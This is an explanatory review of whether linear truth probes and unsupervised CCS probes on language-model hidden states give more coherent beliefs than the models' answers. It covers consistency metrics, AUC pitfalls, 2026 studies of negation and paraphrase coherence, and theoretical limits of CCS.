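# Do truth probes on hidden states show more consistent beliefs than a language model's answers?

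## Truth probes, model answers and what counts as consistent

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. When asked whether a statement is true, it usually gives a verdict, but it sometimes endorses both a statement and its opposite. A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a model computes while processing the statement. Probes have often done better than the same models' answers, and some researchers have concluded that models hold steadier beliefs than their answers suggest. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) stated the aim of finding a technique that determines whether a given model believes a given statement.

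Contradictory answers have at least two possible explanations. The model may have no settled estimate of whether the statement is true, so its response depends on the wording. Or it may have an estimate, but something else, such as a bias towards the word "yes", distorts the answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for such an estimate without using probes. They asked nine models 16 differently framed questions about each case, on subjects such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the responses. It predicted them well for the most capable models. In weaker models the decisions still tracked the inferred number, but the threshold for answering yes changed with the framing and was often higher when the question was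 framed as a bet. So a model can give contradictory answers that are all based on one estimate.

Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who relies on a model's verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes models that answer yes both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it. It points out that an audit that asks only once can therefore pass or fail a system for reasons unrelated to its values. A probe with a consistent verdict would give the auditor better evidence, but only if the consistency comes from the model and not from how researchers built the probe.

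The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list coherence as one of four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects and actual use in producing the output. If a measurement shows that a model strongly believes Paris is in France, we should be able to infer that it strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France, and rewording the sentence should not change the result. Without coherence, we can't say what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree, since people are not perfectly coherent either.

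### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, using information from that token and the ones before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

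Information flows only forwards through the text. In "The city of Bokaro is in India", the hidden state at "Bokaro" may already hold what the model has learned about the city, including its country, but it cannot reflect which country the sentence goes on to name, so it cannot indicate whether the statement is true. Researchers therefore read the hidden state at the end of the statement, or at the end of the whole prompt if they ask the model a question about it. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop and the token before it by experiment. They copied hidden states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, position by position, and recorded where this pushed the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE. Researchers also choose which layer to read. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used the layer where true and false statements were furthest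 apart relative to the scatter within each group.

A linear probe turns the hidden state h(x) of a statement x into a score between 0 and 1:

p(x) = sigmoid(w·h(x) + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and w·h(x) is the weighted sum of those numbers. The offset b shifts that sum up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−t), maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. The weights w also define an arrow in the space of hidden states, called the truth direction. The points with a score of exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary at right angles to this arrow.

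Two ways of finding w from labelled examples are common, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, set them side by side. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, it maximises the sum of y·log p(x) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p(x)) over the training statements. The alternative needs no search. One averages the hidden states of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

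w = mean(true) − mean(false)

Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. They prefer it because logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features that vary in the data, which may help classification but takes w away from the direction that encodes truth. The difference shows up when one adds w to the hidden states of false statements in order to make the model treat them as true. In LLaMA-2-13B, with w taken from statements about cities, the mass-mean direction moved the output 77% of the way from "false" to "true" and the logistic one 13%, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. There can thus be several "truth directions" of similar accuracy in one model. (A third method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, does without labels and requires consistent, confident scores on pairs of opposite answers.)

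Probes detect something in the trained model, but what they detect also depends on the examples used to train them. Bao and colleagues' probes separated true from false perfectly on Llama-3.1-8B, but did little better than guessing when the training was repeated on a copy of the model with random weights. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA items correctly, but only 54% on average in eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When they asked the model to assess the same answers in words, it was right about 63% of the time on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

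### Four ways to read an answer

A readout is any procedure that turns a model's processing into a verdict on a statement. A truth probe is one readout, and there are several others based on the model's answers. Li, He and Li (2026) stress in *Beyond Calibration* that a language model has no single probability for an answer.

The generated answer is the text a user sees, which may be "true", "false" or a paragraph containing neither word. It gives no degree of confidence unless one samples many answers and counts how often each occurs.

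Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher can look at the probabilities of the answer words, or at the probability the model assigns to the statement itself. The statement's probability can be a misleading guide to its truth when the statement is negated. Marks and Tegmark note that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country. Across their city statements, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for plain sentences and −0.63 for negated ones.

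To compute P(True), researchers ask the model whether a statement is true or false, then divide the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has a probability of 0.30 and "false" 0.10, P(True) is 0.75. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, first put six worked examples into the prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asks with both orders of the options ("true or false", "false or true") and averages the results. He leaves a condition out of his statistical comparisons if the two words together have less than 30% of the model's probability.

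Finally, one can ask the model to state a probability. The model generates this number like any other text, and it may differ from the token probabilities for the same question.

P(True) and the probe are computed in similar ways. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the difference between the scores of the two answer words is the logit margin. P(True) is the sigmoid of that margin. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that the margin is itself a weighted sum of the last hidden state, with weights fixed in the model. So when each answer is a single token, P(True) is a linear readout of the same form as the probe, with b set to zero. Its weights come from the model's training, whereas a researcher chose the probe's layer and fitted w, and usually b, to statements with known labels. This gives the probe a considerable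 advantage, so if it is more consistent than P(True), the difference may be partly due to the fitting.

### Negation consistency and paraphrase consistency

A statement and its negation cannot both be true and cannot both be false, so their probabilities must add up to one. The natural measure of failure is the distance from that:

|p(x) + p(not x) − 1|

The values a readout gives a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so a readout that gives them 0.8 and 0.3 is off by 0.1. Li and colleagues average this distance over many pairs. Imel and Qi (2026) use the same quantity in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*. They take the absolute value within each pair before averaging, because otherwise a pair that adds up to 1.3 and one that adds up to 0.7 would cancel out.

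The second measure counts the pairs in which both statements score on the same side of 0.5, so that the readout accepts both or rejects both, whatever the size of the miss. The two measures can disagree. Scores of 0.52 and 0.52 miss by only 0.04, but they are contradictory because the readout accepts both statements. Scores of 0.95 and 0.40 give the sensible verdicts "true" and "false" despite missing by 0.35.

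Imel and Qi add a complication for answers that vary between samples. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance for a statement and, independently, for its negation. Both reports average 0.5, so the averages add up to one, but the sum of an individual pair differs from one by 0.3 on average. Averaging the reports before comparing them therefore makes the model look consistent even though its single answers often aren't.

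A linear probe is consistent under negation when its scores for a statement and its negation add up to one. This happens exactly when w·h(x) + b and w·h(not x) + b are equal and opposite, so that the midpoint between the two hidden states lies on the probe's boundary. A perfectly consistent probe would need this for every pair. The size of a miss also depends on how extreme the scores are. If the two sums are 3 and −2, the scores are 0.95 and 0.12, and their total misses one by 0.07. Doubling w and b changes the scores to 0.998 and 0.018, which reduces the miss to less than 0.02, although neither verdict changes. Li and colleagues raise this problem for comparisons between models. When one probability in a pair is near 0 and the other is near 1, their sum must be close to one, so the more confident system looks more coherent. Li and colleagues therefore also compare the systems on pairs where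 both give similar probabilities. The same problem affects comparisons between a probe and a model's answers, since the length of w depends on technical settings such as the penalty that logistic regression places on large weights.

A paraphrase, by contrast, should leave the verdict unchanged. The flip rate is the share of paraphrases that change it. The spread is how far the score moves, which Imel and Qi measure as the average absolute difference between the scores for the original wording and the paraphrase. Again, one can be large while the other is small. With a cutoff of 0.5, a move from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the verdict but barely changes the score, while a move from 0.98 to 0.60 changes the score a lot without flipping the verdict.

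### Why a perfect ranking can hide contradictions

Most work on probes reports accuracy or, very often, AUC ("area under the curve") instead of either of these. AUC is the chance that a readout scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means that every true statement scores above every false one, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one.

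Laubrock converts AUC into d' (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure that psychologists use to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says yes:

d' = √2·z(AUC)

where z gives the point on the standard normal curve below which that proportion lies. If the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, d' is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d' of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUC of 0.24 about −1. A perfect AUC would make d' infinite, so Laubrock caps it according to the number of statements; with 748 pairs the ceiling is 4.54.

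AUC and d' depend only on the order of the scores. A verdict also depends on the threshold above which the readout counts a statement as true. If a model leans towards "true" and all its scores shift upwards by the same amount, many verdicts change but AUC and d' do not. A badly placed threshold can therefore reduce accuracy to chance but can never make d' negative, as Laubrock points out, because a negative d' requires the order of the scores to be reversed.

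The following invented scores show what a readout might give for Bokaro, a city in India that appears in Marks and Tegmark's statements. The last column shows the scores if the offset b is 1.5 lower and everything else stays the same.

| Statement | In fact | Score | Score with lower b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is in India | true | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Bokaro is not in India | false | 0.60 | 0.25 |
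| Bokaro is in China | false | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Bokaro is not in China | true | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Both true statements score above both false ones, so the AUC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the readout classifies all four statements as true, including both sides of each contradictory pair. The scores add up to 1.55 for the India pair and 1.60 for the China pair, though neither sum should exceed 1. A city cannot be in two countries at once, so the probabilities for India and China should not add up to more than 1 either, but their sum is 1.65.

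Raising the threshold to 0.8 would correct all four verdicts but leave the sums as wrong as before. Lowering b corrects both. The India pair now adds up to 1.06 and the China pair to 1.01, and AUC is still 1. The choice of b therefore determines whether this readout counts as incoherent or nearly perfect, and AUC doesn't reflect that choice. Researchers often set b for the probe but not for the answer. Marks and Tegmark, for example, use no b and instead subtract the mean from their data, which has much the same effect. Subtracting the mean separately for plain and negated statements would remove any constant tendency to score negated sentences too high or too low, so the subtraction alone would produce some consistency.

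The word "consistent" can also mislead here. Bao and colleagues test whether a model has a "consistent" truth direction by checking whether a probe trained on plain statements reaches an AUC above 0.5 on negated ones. This is a fair test of whether the direction carries over, but the invented readout would get a perfect AUC of 1, because the true negated statement (0.90) outranks the false one (0.60), even though its scores contradict each other in both pairs.

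Thresholds also matter for other kinds of probes. *VERS* (2026) trains a probe to predict where a useful moment of doubt is about to begin in a model's reasoning, with an AUC of 0.84. Such moments follow only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks, and the system intervenes at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores. Even if that 10% included every useful moment, about 19 out of 20 interventions would be false alarms.

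### Consistency is not accuracy

A readout that gives 0.5 to every statement is perfectly consistent, because the scores for a statement and its negation add up to one and paraphrasing never changes them. Imel and Qi point out that a constant 0.5 has a Brier loss (the squared distance between a probability and the outcome) of 0.25 whatever the truth is, and contains no information about it. A readout that gives 0.1 to each true statement and 0.9 to each false one is just as consistent, since the pairs still add up to one, but its AUC is 0 because it ranks every false statement above every true one.

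A readout can be consistent across paraphrases but inconsistent under negation. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to every sentence. It passes every paraphrase test because rewording a sentence never changes its verdict. But the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should sum to 1, and here they sum to 1.90, so the readout contradicts itself on every pair. Villuri and colleagues describe a similar case, a model that answered YES to all 1,200 questions they put to it.

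Even a consistent and accurate readout may be tracking something other than what the model takes to be true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a text is. Herrmann and Levinstein name other properties a probe might track, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence, or whether it is true and easy to verify. These properties follow the rules of negation and rewording closely enough that a coherence test would not distinguish them from truth. They also match the truth on simple, settled facts, such as the location of Bokaro, so a probe tracking one of them would also be accurate on those facts.

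## How consistent models' answers are: tests from 2026

Li and colleagues tested two systems on 480 statements and their negations, and read one of the systems in two ways. The statements came from 100 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, a dataset for testing inference, and 60 medical research questions in PubMedQA. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item. A sentence pair is labeled "entailment" if the first sentence makes the second definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. One request asked whether it is true that the label is entailment, and a separate request asked whether it is true that the label is not entailment. The same two questions were asked about the other labels, so each item yields three pairs of a statement and its negation.

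The first system was Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. The second was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, which Li and colleagues ran with reasoning switched off. They recorded Qwen's first-token probability, which is P(True) with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, and also asked Qwen to write down a probability for each answer.

| Readout | Average miss from 1 | Average sum | Yes to both | No to both |
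|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's first-token answers and its stated probabilities err in opposite directions. The first-token answers reject both the statement and its negation in 41% of pairs, while the stated probabilities more often accept both. For "entailment", the first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement and only 0.42 for its negation. Both readouts used the same weights, items and questions, and only the last line of the prompt differed (one asked for a single word, the other for probabilities). Qwen's measured consistency therefore depends on which output is used.

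The measure matters too. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) analyses a score that penalises a pair only when its probabilities add up to more than one:

max(0, p(x) + p(not x) − 1)

A model that gives every statement and its negation the same probability, at or below 0.5, gets a perfect score. All 196 of Qwen's double rejections would pass this test, because two probabilities below 0.5 cannot add up to more than 1.

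Stated probabilities can also look consistent because a model uses so few values. Qwen's 960 stated answers took only eight values, and 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05. When Qwen states 0.95 for one half of a pair and 0.05 for the other, the two sum to exactly one, so many pairs are perfectly consistent and the failures are large. Qwen's stated probabilities summed to a value more than 0.1 away from one in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but they gave contradictory verdicts on 57 pairs, compared with 32 for Jev.

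Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of this in another Qwen model. When they reworded a question, the model's stated confidence in its answer moved by only 0.025 on average. The share of 16 sampled answers that agreed with each other moved by 0.163, partly because 16 samples give a noisy estimate. But the stated confidence was close to 1 nearly all the time, whether or not the answer was right. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, its stated confidences in them added up to about six on average, although at most one of the answers could be correct. The sampled share separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the stated confidence and 0.60 for the token-based readout.

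### Contradictions without the word "not"

The word "not" does not seem to explain these results, although language models have long had trouble with negation. Li and colleagues could check this because, with only three labels, "not entailment" means the same as "neutral or contradiction". The three labels' probabilities must add up to one, so a coherent system gives single labels an average probability of 1/3 and their complements an average of 2/3. Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.24 for single labels, 0.50 for complements worded with "not" and 0.43 for complements worded with "or". Its answers were therefore less coherent without the "not". This is partly a measurement problem, because "yes" and "no" together had less than 80% of the model's probability in 30% of the "or" questions. Leaving those cases out reduces the average miss for "or" from 0.343 to 0.278, which is still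 about as large as the miss for "not".

The stated probabilities, by contrast, were nearly right for single labels, at 0.34, and too high for complements with "not", at 0.71. So a correction that improves one readout would make the other worse.

Imel and Qi avoided negation in their main test. They invented 24 small worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes. In one, a box contains a single token that is either red or blue. The model plays a participant in a group discussion and must report the probability of a claim, such as "the token is red". The prompt gives the participant's current probability and the probabilities that four peers have reported. In half the cases, it also includes an audit record that states the actual outcome.

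The complementary prompt asks about "blue" instead, replaces every probability p with 1 − p, and leaves the audit record unchanged. A participant who gave "red" 0.25 now gives "blue" 0.75. Both prompts contain the same information, so the two reports should add up to one. For comparison, Imel and Qi also paraphrased each claim without changing any numbers.

Imel and Qi tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, with and without the audit record. In all six combinations, the miss between complementary reports was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a paraphrase. A model can therefore pass a paraphrase test and still contradict itself, even when the prompts don't contain the word "not". When they replaced "is blue" with "is not red", the misses grew for Qwen and Llama but shrank for Gemma. The tests don't establish that opposites are harder for a model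 than synonyms, because the complementary prompt changes five numbers as well as a word.

The failures were uneven. When the prompt included the audit record, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs added up to exactly one. The average miss across all pairs was 0.17, so the other 73 must have missed by about two thirds on average. In those cases, the model's two reports were close to contradictory, even though the prompt stated the answer.

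Imel and Qi wrote negations for 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations. Qwen's probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to one, but the sum was off by 0.33 on average. The average sum was 1.35 for claims that the fact-checkers had confirmed and 1.02 for claims they had refuted. The average for refuted claims is close to one because sums above and below one cancelled out, and the individual pairs were still off by 0.29 on average.

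### Irrelevant notes, repeated questions and joint questions

Averaging repeated answers would remove contradictions caused by random variation. Imel and Qi drew 80 answers to each question in six of their worlds. With the audit record visible, averaging reduced Llama's mean error only from 0.184 to 0.168. Qwen gave the same answer all 80 times, so averaging changed nothing.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) reached the same conclusion with a betting test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its complement 0.3. A bettor who treats these numbers as prices can sell half a bet on each, collect 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, and pay out 0.50 in either case. The guaranteed profit is 0.05, half the difference between the probabilities' sum and 1. With more than two events, Andrews and Sarkar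 compute the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee for a total stake of 1. This profit is zero only if all the probabilities are consistent with each other.

They showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked in which of four ranges the next day's return would fall. The four ranges give 14 possible events, counting combinations such as "in either of the two lowest ranges", and they asked about each event in a separate session. Guaranteed profits varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied little, with Brier losses between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but the differences in accuracy gave little indication of how much the models differed in coherence.

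Adding events to the set can never reduce the guaranteed profit, so the probabilities of any event and its complement can miss a sum of 1 by at most twice that profit. For GPT-OSS-120B this limit is about 0.004 on average, far below the gap for any readout in Li and colleagues' study. However, the tasks differ, because a model can estimate the probability of a return by counting through the 60 numbers in the prompt, while judging what a medical passage supports involves no such procedure.

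Even this model's probabilities became less coherent when the prompt included irrelevant information. Andrews and Sarkar added notes saying, for example, that the user's phone battery was at 70%, that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that the user felt optimistic. Most of the notes increased the guaranteed profit, sometimes tenfold. The increase means that the model's separate answers changed in ways that were inconsistent with each other, as would happen if "70%" raised the probabilities of both an event and its complement. If a note had only moved the whole forecast up or down, the probabilities would have stayed coherent. Relevant information could also reduce coherence, as it did when the prompt named the company and included a news headline about it.

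Averaging five answers reduced the incoherence only a little, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds. Asking about an event and its complement in the same prompt helped more, and asking about all 14 events at once nearly eliminated the incoherence. Pairing events that were neither complements nor special cases of each other increased it. The improvement from asking related questions together may not reflect a steadier estimate, because a model that sees both an event and its complement can answer the second question by subtracting its first answer from one.

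### Answers that ignore the negation

The studies discussed so far concern probabilities, whereas Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, looked at what models write when an open question contains a negation. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" Any answer other than Madrid is then correct, and a sensible one would name another city. They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, and used a language model to judge whether the answer to the negated question repeated the original answer.

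All eight models often repeated their answers, at rates from 37% for Gemma 3-27B to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B. The rate was 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these repeats may be reasonable responses to strange questions. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical or ambiguous questions but deliberately kept ones that nobody would normally ask. A model that answers "Madrid" may be treating the "not" as a mistake. Repeated answers are therefore weaker evidence of contradictory beliefs than a "yes" to both a statement and its negation.

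The repetition became more common as the models became more confident in their original answers. A model might contradict itself because its estimate is unsettled or because its answer is distorted. If the estimate is unsettled, contradictions should be concentrated where the model's confidence is low. Jev fits this pattern, with an average miss that fell from 0.142 for its least confident answers to 0.018 for its most confident. Qwen's average first-token miss barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.272. Something other than doubt about the fact seems to cause Qwen's first-token misses, as it does the repeated answers.

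Yoon and colleagues also studied one of Gemma 3-12B's attention heads, which are components that draw information from earlier tokens. This head helps retrieve the original answer from words such as "Spain". The negation reduced the head's attention to those words from 36% to 9% when the model successfully changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer. The negation therefore affected the hidden states even when the answer stayed the same, so a probe might detect a difference that the answer doesn't show.

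### What a probe would have to beat

The best answers now come very close to perfect negation consistency. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the chances that each candidate would win particular states in the 2020 US presidential election. The sum of its probabilities for Trump and Biden in the same state differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people who had answered the same questions before the election. However, the prompt made consistency easier for GPT-5 because it always included the model's seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5's figure for one candidate was in the prompt when it gave the other. It also never had to judge a sentence with "not" in it. GPT-5 was less consistent on questions where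 subtracting from 1 was not enough. In 19% of cases, it gave two wins together a higher probability than one of those wins alone.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked every question in a separate call, so the models had no earlier answers to copy from. Seven models, all with reasoning enabled, read short records, such as how often various news sources had been right, and estimated probabilities from them. Across all the checks that probabilities add up to one, the median miss was between 0.000 and 0.020, depending on the model. This shows that stated probabilities can satisfy the rule even when each question is asked separately. However, the median does not show how large the worst misses were, and because the records supplied the relevant facts, the test does not cover knowledge that a model must recall.

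A harder check was whether a direct estimate agreed with one built up from parts. To estimate whether a factory will close, for instance, one can first estimate how likely it is that a newspaper is careful, then how likely the closure is if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless:

P(closes) = P(careful)·P(closes if careful) + P(careless)·P(closes if careless)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points of consistency on average. Other models did worse, and to find out why, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, whereas much of Gemini's remained in every wording. Averaging over paraphrases would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. Answers to the wording that drew out more reasoning were no more coherent than answers to the others.

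The models and tasks differ across these results, so they don't give a single benchmark for probes. A probe has to be compared with answers from the same model on the same statements, including that model's best readout. On Li and colleagues' pairs, a probe of Qwen3.8-27B with an average miss of 0.20 would be more consistent than the first token but less consistent than the stated probabilities. Reporting only the comparison with the first token would make the hidden states look more consistent than the output, even though asking the model for probabilities would have reversed the result.

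The probe and the answers should also have the same information, so if a probe's training or scoring uses both halves of each pair, the answers should use both too. Imel and Qi show a simple way to do this, which is to average the probability of a statement with one minus the probability of its complement. Answers of 0.8 and 0.3 then become 0.75 and 0.25. The repaired answers always add up to one, whatever the model believes, and so would the scores of a probe that combined the two halves in the same way.

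## A probe trained to be consistent: contrast-consistent search

Much of the case for steadier beliefs in hidden states began with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), in which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). They were concerned that models trained to imitate or please people will repeat people's errors. Labels written by people could pass the same errors on to a probe, so CCS trains a probe without labels. It uses the fact that the answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no, and looks for a direction in the hidden states along which the scores obey this rule.

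A CCS probe is trained to be consistent, so its consistency is not evidence that the model has consistent beliefs. Such evidence has to come from results that the training did not reward, such as accuracy or other kinds of consistency.

### How the method works

Each yes/no question gives two texts that end in opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). The two texts form a contrast pair, in which one is true and the other false. Many of Burns and colleagues' pairs were longer, for example a film review followed by "positive" or "negative". The language model processes both texts, and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token of each.

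The two hidden states differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" hidden state, and do the same for "No". Centring the two groups separately already produces some consistency, as it does with plain and negated statements. When b is zero, w·h(x+) and w·h(x−) cancel on average for any weights w, though they may not cancel in a given pair.

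The probe itself is an ordinary linear one. Training looks for the w and b that give the smallest loss, which is the average over all pairs of two penalties added together:

consistency penalty = [p(x+) + p(x−) − 1]²

confidence penalty = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency penalty is the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two scores, so it is zero for a probe that scores everything 0.5. The confidence penalty is small only when at least one of the two scores is near 0, and it is zero for a probe that scores everything 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The invented readout's scores for the two sentences about Bokaro and India, 0.95 and 0.60, have a loss of 0.66.

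The confidence penalty also changes what a score means, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) point out in *Still no lie detector for language models*. Scores of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation add up to one but have a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have almost none. Training therefore pushes scores towards the extremes even if the model is uncertain, and this makes the probe look more coherent. A CCS score can at best indicate whether the model takes a statement to be true, not how strongly.

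To answer a question, the probe combines its two scores:

½[p(x+) + 1 − p(x−)]

A result above 0.5 counts as one answer and a result below 0.5 as the other, but training cannot determine which one is "yes", because if a pair's scores add up to one, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test questions and reported the better accuracy.

### What the probe achieved

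Burns and colleagues tested six models. GPT-J processes text from left to right, as most chatbots do. RoBERTa and DeBERTa process it in both directions. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that produces the answer. The questions came from ten datasets on subjects such as sentiment, news topics and common sense. Most datasets supplied 600 questions for training and 400 for testing, and each question appeared in about nine prompt wordings.

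For comparison, Burns and colleagues took the model's own answer to be whichever of the two answer words had the higher log-probability. They also tried shifting the threshold so that the model chose each answer equally often. These are the averages for five models, leaving out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets:

| Readout | Accuracy | Spread across wordings |
|---|---|---|
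| Model's answers | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Answers with shifted threshold | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS probe | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

The loss contains no labels, so it did not guarantee that the probe would be accurate. It also did not guarantee that a probe would work on a different task, yet probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. The probes' accuracy and transfer are therefore real findings about the hidden states, but their advantage over the models' answers is modest. Shifting the answers' threshold raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and CCS added another 4.0. Most of that 4.0-point gain came from T5, where the probe was 12.7 points ahead. Over the other four models, the probe's average advantage was less than 2 points, and on RoBERTa the answers were more accurate.

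The reduced spread in accuracy comes closest to showing steadier belief. Burns and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings of each dataset, and CCS roughly halved it. The drop was clear for UnifiedQA, where the spread fell from 7.1 to 2.7 points while accuracy rose by less than 2 points. The loss does not directly reward agreement between wordings. But Burns and colleagues trained the probe on the same wordings they tested, and they centred the hidden states separately for each wording, which removes any constant effect of the wording.

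Stable accuracy also does not guarantee consistency across paraphrases. A probe could be right on 71% of questions with each of two wordings but make its errors on entirely different questions, so that its verdict flips on 58% of all questions. The spread in accuracy cannot rule this out.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt. One of the answers was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models answered about as well as before, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a CCS probe on the same model's encoder rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This does not establish that UnifiedQA still represented the correct answers when it gave wrong ones. A list with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual. In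 the decoder, the probe's accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as that of the model's answers.

The largest gap between probe and output came when Burns and colleagues put the word "positive" or "negative" before an Amazon review instead of after it, using a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. CCS classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly from the last hidden state, while a readout based on the model's output at that position got 71.6% right. The hidden states clearly contained information that this output lacked. But a verdict wasn't the expected output at that position, so the gap isn't a disagreement between what the model believes and what it says.

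### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that in principle any yes/no feature of the questions does. Let h be such a feature, with the value 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Now suppose that a probe gives these scores:

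p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

The two scores add up to 1, so the consistency penalty is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence penalty is also zero. The combined score is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so the probe's answer is just the value of the feature. In the example below, the feature is whether the question mentions Bokaro.

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Verdict |
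|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Bokaro in India? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Bokaro in China? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is 7 a prime number? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is 9 a prime number? | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

This probe has a perfect loss but gets only half the questions right, which is chance accuracy. Swapping its "yes" and "no" answers doesn't improve this. It also labels as true two claims that place Bokaro in different countries. The loss doesn't penalize this contradiction because it only compares the two halves of the same pair.

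A real probe never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for ordinary scores. Any probe can be changed to give any desired set of verdicts by replacing both scores in a pair with one minus themselves wherever the probe's verdict differs from the desired one. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The verdict flips, but the consistency penalty stays the same because both sums miss one by 0.1. For the theorem to hold, they had to correct the confidence penalty, which originally fell when a score was near 0 but not when one was near 1. With their symmetrical version, the changed probe has exactly the same loss as the original, whichever set of verdicts is chosen.

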